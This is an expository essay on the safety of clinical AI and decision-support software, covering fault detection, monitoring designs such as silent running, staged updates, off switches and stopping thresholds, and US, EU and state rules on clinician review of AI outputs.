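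Errors in newer tools may be harder to track. ECRI (2026) says that no central body in American health care tracks how often clinical AI tools give wrong or misleading outputs, or how often these reach patients. It surveyed 124 people, most of them responsible for quality, safety or compliance. In the past year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was wrong, 34% had not and 35% were unsure. Nine per cent said that an error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The tools included language-model assistants and programs that write up consultations. The survey is too small to give a national rate, and it did not establish whether any two respondents had encountered the same fault. But because so many of these respondents were unsure whether they had seen an error, the lack of a known case like QRISK2 among language models is weak evidence that they have no shared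 faults.

Hundreds of American hospitals use AI software to detect staff stealing drugs. HealthDay's *At A Tennessee Hospital, Nurse Stole Fentanyl And AI Missed It* (2026) reports that at one of them, a program called Sentri7 failed for months to flag a nurse who was taking leftover fentanyl. Hospitals have no duty to report such malfunctions, so the others could not easily learn whether they had the same problem. One expert suspected that the hospital had used the software wrongly, in which case the fault might not have been shared. Sentri7 monitors staff rather than advising on treatment, but the same gap in reporting affects decision support.

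Monitoring data could settle much of this disagreement. The data would need to show when each fault began, when someone noticed it, when it was corrected and how many patients had suffered irreversible harm by then. This would apply the time-slack test to everyone who uses the tool. The defenders are right if most faults are corrected before more than a few patients suffer such harm, and wrong if delays of several years are common for diseases that do their damage in months.

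Different faults require different measurements. Counting alerts would have revealed the surge in sepsis alerts but not whether the alerts were correct. It would probably have missed the QRISK2 error, because some scores were too high and others too low, so the average may hardly have changed. Entering a fixed set of invented patients in SystmOne and comparing their scores with the online calculator's would have caught that error. Such a test would not have exposed the use of cost as a stand-in for illness, because the software was predicting cost as its makers intended.

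Recorded faults are a biased sample because they include only those that someone found. A fault that has gone unnoticed for ten years does not appear in any list of discovery times, so these lists make detection look quicker than it is. A fairer test would be to choose installed tools at random, check each against independent results whether or not anyone has complained, and trace every fault back to the day it began. The number of old faults found this way would show how many had not come to light through complaints or chance.

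## Keeping the coupling loose: design, monitoring and law

Perrow would abandon only systems that could cause a catastrophe. A sepsis score that prompts a nurse to look at one patient poses no such risk, so a hospital should correct the tool and limit what it can do on its own rather than abandon it.

Keeping a system loosely coupled usually means giving up some efficiency. *Accidents, Normal* contrasts Canadian nuclear reactors, which are reportedly safer and more forgiving, with the far more efficient American ones. American power companies had scaled up a small naval design to an unsafe size to save money. Hospitals make a similar choice on a smaller scale whenever they remove a check to save time.

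### When automation would change the answer

The same drug recommendation can reach a patient in several ways. The software can add it to a list, interrupt the doctor with it, or fill in an order for the doctor to sign. It can also place an order that goes ahead unless someone cancels it within ten minutes, or send the dose straight to an infusion pump.

The biggest change comes when an order no longer needs a doctor's signature and goes ahead unless someone cancels it. If everyone is too busy to review the order, the patient now gets the drug, whereas before nothing would have happened. The software's errors are therefore most likely to get through during the hospital's busiest hours.

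This tightens the coupling, but a catastrophe also requires many victims. Suppose 200 hospitals share a program that sets drug doses with no human decision, and it handles a total of 100,000 orders a week. A faulty update makes it give ten times the correct dose in 1% of orders. If the hospitals take a day to notice and stop it, about 143 patients will receive an overdose. If the drug is lethal at that dose, one fault could kill people on the scale that worried Perrow.

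Even then, his other remedies are worth trying first. A dose limit built into the pump, which the program cannot change, would stop most of these overdoses. Sending the update to a few hospitals first would limit the rest to those hospitals. The case for abandoning the program becomes strong only if neither remedy is possible and the program's benefits don't justify the remaining danger.

### Before staff see an alert

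A hospital should first test the tool on its own past patients. The four health systems that tested the revised Epic model needed thresholds between 14 and 37 to catch the same share of sepsis cases, so a borrowed threshold can be badly wrong. To estimate a sensitivity *p* to within a margin *d* with 95% confidence, the test needs about 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*d*² patients with the disease. For a sensitivity near 60% and a margin of 10 percentage points, that is 92 patients. If 4% of patients have sepsis, the hospital needs records from about 2,300 stays. Halving the margin requires four times as many stays, so a small hospital may have to pool its records with those of similar hospitals.

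Old records can't show whether the live data feed works. A laboratory result may carry the time the blood was drawn but reach the software two hours later, so a test on old records can make the tool look faster than it will be on the ward. Running the tool on current patients without showing clinicians its output exposes such delays. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is considering this kind of test, under the name "shadow deployment", as one form of evidence that a device works as intended.

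Silent running also gives the hospital a baseline for measuring what the alerts later change, but it doesn't show how staff will respond to them. The hospital should set the length of the silent period in advance, based on the number of cases it needs, because patients may be missing a useful warning in the meantime. It must also decide what anyone watching the scores should do if a patient appears to be in immediate danger.

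### Once staff can act on the output

An interruptive alert stops the clinician's work until they respond, while a passive one waits on the screen. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) tested an extreme interruptive alert at two Philadelphia hospitals. It almost completely blocked doctors from prescribing the blood thinner warfarin together with an antibiotic that strengthens its effect. Doctors dropped the order after 57% of these alerts, compared with 13.5% in the control group. But the researchers stopped the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment for four patients who needed one of the drugs.

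Interruption therefore works, which is also why it can do harm. It makes most sense when an error would soon cause serious harm and most alerts are correct. For less urgent problems, a passive cue may be enough, like the one that halved unintentional duplicate laboratory orders in an emergency department.

A human decision is most useful just before the last step that staff can't reverse. Radiotherapy planning software can revise a plan many times without affecting the patient, so the most useful check comes before staff turn on the beam. The evidence for such checks is mixed. Pharmacists at the hospital that Koppel and colleagues studied rejected about 4% of orders, but radiologists in the mammography experiment usually accepted wrong advice.

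Updates need similar care, because a new version can invalidate what the hospital learned from testing the old one. In the earlier example, a faulty update causes 2.5 extra wrong results a week at each of 200 hospitals. If the vendor sends the update to all of them at once, it causes 2,000 extra errors in four weeks, compared with 100 if the vendor starts with ten hospitals. Those ten would normally have about 1,000 errors in that time, with a typical chance variation of 31, so an extra 100 would stand out if someone was checking results. A staged release would have caught the CrowdStrike fault within minutes, because the first computers to receive the update would have crashed.

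### When something goes wrong

Staff need a way to switch the tool off, and somebody on duty must have the authority to do so. The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts when they surged, whereas British practices kept using the faulty QRISK2 calculator for months after the first warnings.

When the software is off, the screen should display a message stating that it is off and what to do instead. If the alert box is merely empty, a nurse may take the lack of an alert to mean that the patient is fine.

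The off switch is only useful if staff can manage without the tool. Nystrom suggests that simulations designed to make a tool fail can also help a hospital develop contingency plans. In a drill, a hospital could switch off the sepsis score without notice on a busy afternoon and measure how long nurses take to identify the sickest patients. It could then use that time in the time-slack formula. The outage in Singapore showed that hospitals can run on manual procedures for several hours.

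All of these measures can decay while still existing on paper:

| Measure | Main cost | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Local testing | Analysts' time and a wait for enough cases | Nobody can produce local figures for the current version |
| Silent running | Patients may miss a useful warning | No end date, or staff have begun looking up the hidden scores |
| Interruptive display | Attention taken from other patients | Clinicians close the window within a second or two |
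| Human decision before an irreversible step | Delay | Reviewers approve planted errors as readily as good advice |
| Staged updates | Corrections also reach most hospitals later | Most updates go out under an exception for urgent changes |
| Off switch | No help from the tool while it is off | The night staff don't know who may use it |
| Manual procedure | Time for drills | A drill takes longer than a patient could safely wait |
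| Monitoring | Regular audits and someone's salary | The count passes the stopping threshold and the tool stays on |

### A named person and a stopping threshold

Someone needs to be responsible for monitoring. Leveson, Thomas and colleagues, in *A Safety Management System for Health Information Technology (HIT)*, list ill-defined responsibility and poor flow of information among the common causes of accidents across industries. They recommend that one person have overall responsibility for safety and report directly to the head of the organisation. Their advice is for the US veterans' health system, which has 170 inpatient facilities and more than 400 interfaces between computer systems. A small hospital could give the job to a senior doctor or pharmacist, as long as that person has the time and can overrule the department that wanted the tool.

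The owner needs records as well as authority. Leveson and colleagues want a log of known hazards and what became of each, because without one an overstretched technical team can't tell which repairs are urgent. They also want the reason for each decision rule attached to the rule, so that a programmer who later changes the rule knows what it was meant to prevent. Most of this advice comes from experience in other industries, and Leveson and colleagues do not report a trial showing that it makes decision support safer.

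The hospital should also decide in advance what result would make it switch the tool off. Otherwise, people who have grown used to the tool will have to decide during a crisis. Suppose monthly audits find an average of 8 serious cases that the tool missed. If the misses are independent, their number follows a Poisson distribution, which describes how counts of rare events vary by chance. If nothing changed, the hospital would find 15 or more misses in a month only about once in five years. If a fault doubled the average, the hospital would have a 63% chance of finding at least 15 in the first month and an 86% chance of doing so at least once in the first two. A threshold of 15 would therefore cause few needless stops and catch a serious fault fairly soon.

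A small hospital that usually finds one miss a month would do much worse. A threshold of 4 would cause needless stops about as rarely, but if the hospital's misses doubled, it would have only a 14% chance of reaching 4 in any one month and would take seven months on average to do so. Small hospitals therefore need to pool their counts or let the vendor pool them.

The audit has to include patients who had no alert, since nobody else will report them. It should also include cases where nothing went wrong. *Accidents, Normal* points out that investigators who find two conditions after an accident tend to blame them without looking at plants that had both conditions but no accident. If a hospital finds that staff overrode an alert before a patient died, it needs to know how often they override the same alert safely.

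### How US law protects review and time

American law gives software makers a reason to keep two of the three buffers, clinician review and time. In 2016 Congress exempted software from device regulation if it meets four criteria. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information, must support or make recommendations to a health professional, and must be intended to let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that advises patients directly does not qualify.

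The statute does not mention time, but FDA considers it when interpreting the statute, reasoning that automation bias increases when people have to act urgently. No criterion concerns alternatives, so software can qualify even if the hospital has no other way to do the job.

FDA's current guidance recommends that makers explain in plain language how they developed and tested the algorithm, and that the software's output identify missing or corrupted data. One of its examples is software that recommends follow-up after a mammogram. The makers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, and doctors have time to consider its advice. FDA would still regulate it as a device because the makers do not adequately disclose which information it uses or which variables mattered most for a patient.

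Makers can therefore avoid device regulation by preserving a real opportunity for clinicians to review the software's recommendations, or they can satisfy FDA that the software is safe and effective enough without that review, as the company behind IDx-DR did. The exemption leaves a gap because it depends only on the maker's intent. Leveson and colleagues observe that most American health software has no explicit requirement for safe design, apart from medical devices that need review before sale. A tool exempted because clinicians are meant to review its recommendations may thus be used in a hospital where nobody reviews them.

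### The 2022 and 2026 guidance

FDA published its interpretation of the four criteria in September 2022 and revised it in January 2026. Neither version is legally binding, but both indicate which software the agency intends to regulate.

| | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time-critical use | Fails the third criterion, which covers software "not intended to support time-critical decision-making" | Fails the fourth, because a professional is "unlikely to have sufficient time to independently review the basis" |
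| A single recommendation | Fails the third criterion | Still fails, but FDA does not intend to enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
| A risk score for a specific disease | Counts as a specific output and fails the third criterion | FDA would not enforce the rules for one example, a score for future heart and circulatory disease |

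For time-critical software, FDA has mostly changed its legal argument. In 2022, the lawyer Brad Thompson attacked FDA for adding time-critical decisions to the definition of a regulated device (McCarty, 2022, *EBG's Thompson rips FDA guidance for CDS software*). The 2026 argument is easier to defend because it relies on independent review, which is in the statute. Covington concludes that FDA has not changed its overall approach to urgent decisions. An alarm for stroke or sepsis, for instance, remains a device.

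The change to single recommendations is more substantial. In 2022 FDA argued that clinicians are more likely to accept a recommendation without considering other information if it is the only one offered than if it is part of a list. The 2026 text omits this argument. The new policy has good reasons behind it, since a list padded with unsuitable drugs wastes time and may lead someone to choose one of them. But the earlier concern remains, and the mammography experiment, in which radiologists saw one suggested grade, supports it. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call it unusual that FDA made changes of this size without seeking public comment.

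FDA's own examples show how much now depends on timing. In each row below, the two programs do similar jobs:

| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA regulates as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts future heart and circulatory events | Predicts such an event in the next 24 hours |
| Chooses a care pathway for chronic back pain | Chooses one for back pain after an injury |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and a year after a lung transplant | Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate action |

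This is close to the time-slack test, but FDA classifies the intended use, while slack depends on the hospital. Even if there is a day to correct a program's errors, a hospital that takes two days to read the output may have no slack.

On 29 January FDA reissued the guidance with a small correction that removed leftover references to time-critical decisions. This version was still current on FDA's website in September.

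### The discussion paper of August 2026

Neither version of the guidance deals directly with language models. In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on a discussion paper about medical devices that use generative AI, which produces new text or images (FDA, 2026). The paper is not guidance and changes no rules.

It proposes judging a device's risk on two scales, one for how independently the device acts and one for how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) places a health risk score at the informational end of the independence scale, and prescribing a drug or starting a set of orders at the autonomous end. This scale corresponds roughly to the premise of clinician review. The consequences scale adds a measure of hazard, which critics found missing from Perrow's chart.

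FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty about a device before it goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. This could be sensible for software whose answers vary and whose underlying model changes, since no test before sale can cover every question users might ask. But FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* warns that the paper's ideas for control after sale may need new legal powers. Without those powers, FDA could end up with weaker evidence before sale and no way to require the later evidence meant to make up for it.

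FDA received more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The head of its digital health centre has said the goal is formal guidance, Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, wants Congress to write separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. He argues in RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* that such models should be neither regulated as commercial devices nor left unregulated.

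### European and state rules

The European Union makes human oversight a duty rather than a condition for an exemption. Article 14 of its AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, override an output and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. The VA kept its detailed logs for 30 days.

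The act does not generally require a person to approve each output. An autonomous eye-screening system could probably comply without a clinician reading the photographs, if someone monitored its results and could stop it. The act is therefore more likely to ensure that someone is responsible for the system and can switch it off than that someone reviews each patient's result.

The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed these duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the act itself lists, including emergency triage of patients, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, including many medical devices.

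Since September 2025, Texas has required practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review the records it creates. A California law that took effect in January 2025 prevents insurers from letting AI alone deny care as medically unnecessary, and reserves that decision for a licensed professional. Neither law can guarantee that the review is careful.

By contrast, Utah announced a pilot with the company Doctronic in January 2026 in which software renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs without a doctor's approval. The plan excluded some riskier drugs, such as painkillers with a potential for abuse, and required doctors to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs before the software could act alone. This staged introduction could still miss rare errors. If the software made a dangerous error once in 500 renewals on average, there would be a 61% chance of seeing none in the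 first 250. The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in Congress in January 2025, would allow AI to prescribe if the state authorised it and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised the software.

### Whether to require review

Supporters of mandatory review can argue that a clinician often has information the software lacks. A professional may also be better able than a patient to recognise a questionable answer, as National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* notes. The requirement also keeps clinicians' skills in practice and leaves someone able to notice errors that no designer foresaw.

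Opponents reply that the review may be a formality. In 2026 the FDA gave its Breakthrough designation, which speeds development but does not permit sale, to two programs that draft chest X-ray reports for a radiologist to check. A radiologist who signs fifty good drafts in a morning may not read the fifty-first closely, and no one could tell from the signature.

Review can also delay care or make it unaffordable. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a framework that is too strict or too loose could delay patients' access to useful tools. The Chamber represents device manufacturers, so it has an interest in lighter rules, but its concern about access is fair. In the invented group of 1,000 people screened for diabetic eye disease, 752 had a negative result, and 26 of those results were wrong. A specialist who spent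 two minutes rereading the photographs behind each negative result would need 25 hours. That is about an hour for each missed case if the specialist found them all, which is unlikely given the German results.

The balance is different for prescription renewal, because a pharmacist or doctor who takes two minutes to check the latest kidney test may have information that the software never received. The case for requiring review is strongest where the reviewer has independent information and there would be little time to correct a mistake later, and weak where the reviewer would only look at the same picture again.

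If a regulator removes the review, patient safety depends on the software's accuracy and on monitoring. An eye-screening service could recall a random 5% of patients with negative results for a full examination through dilated pupils. Among 20,000 people screened, that would mean 752 examinations and about 26 cases that the software had missed. If a fault doubled the software's misses, the sample would contain about 52, far more than chance would explain. But the sample would directly protect only the patients in it. The other 95% would depend on the service recalling everyone the faulty version had cleared, in time to save their sight.
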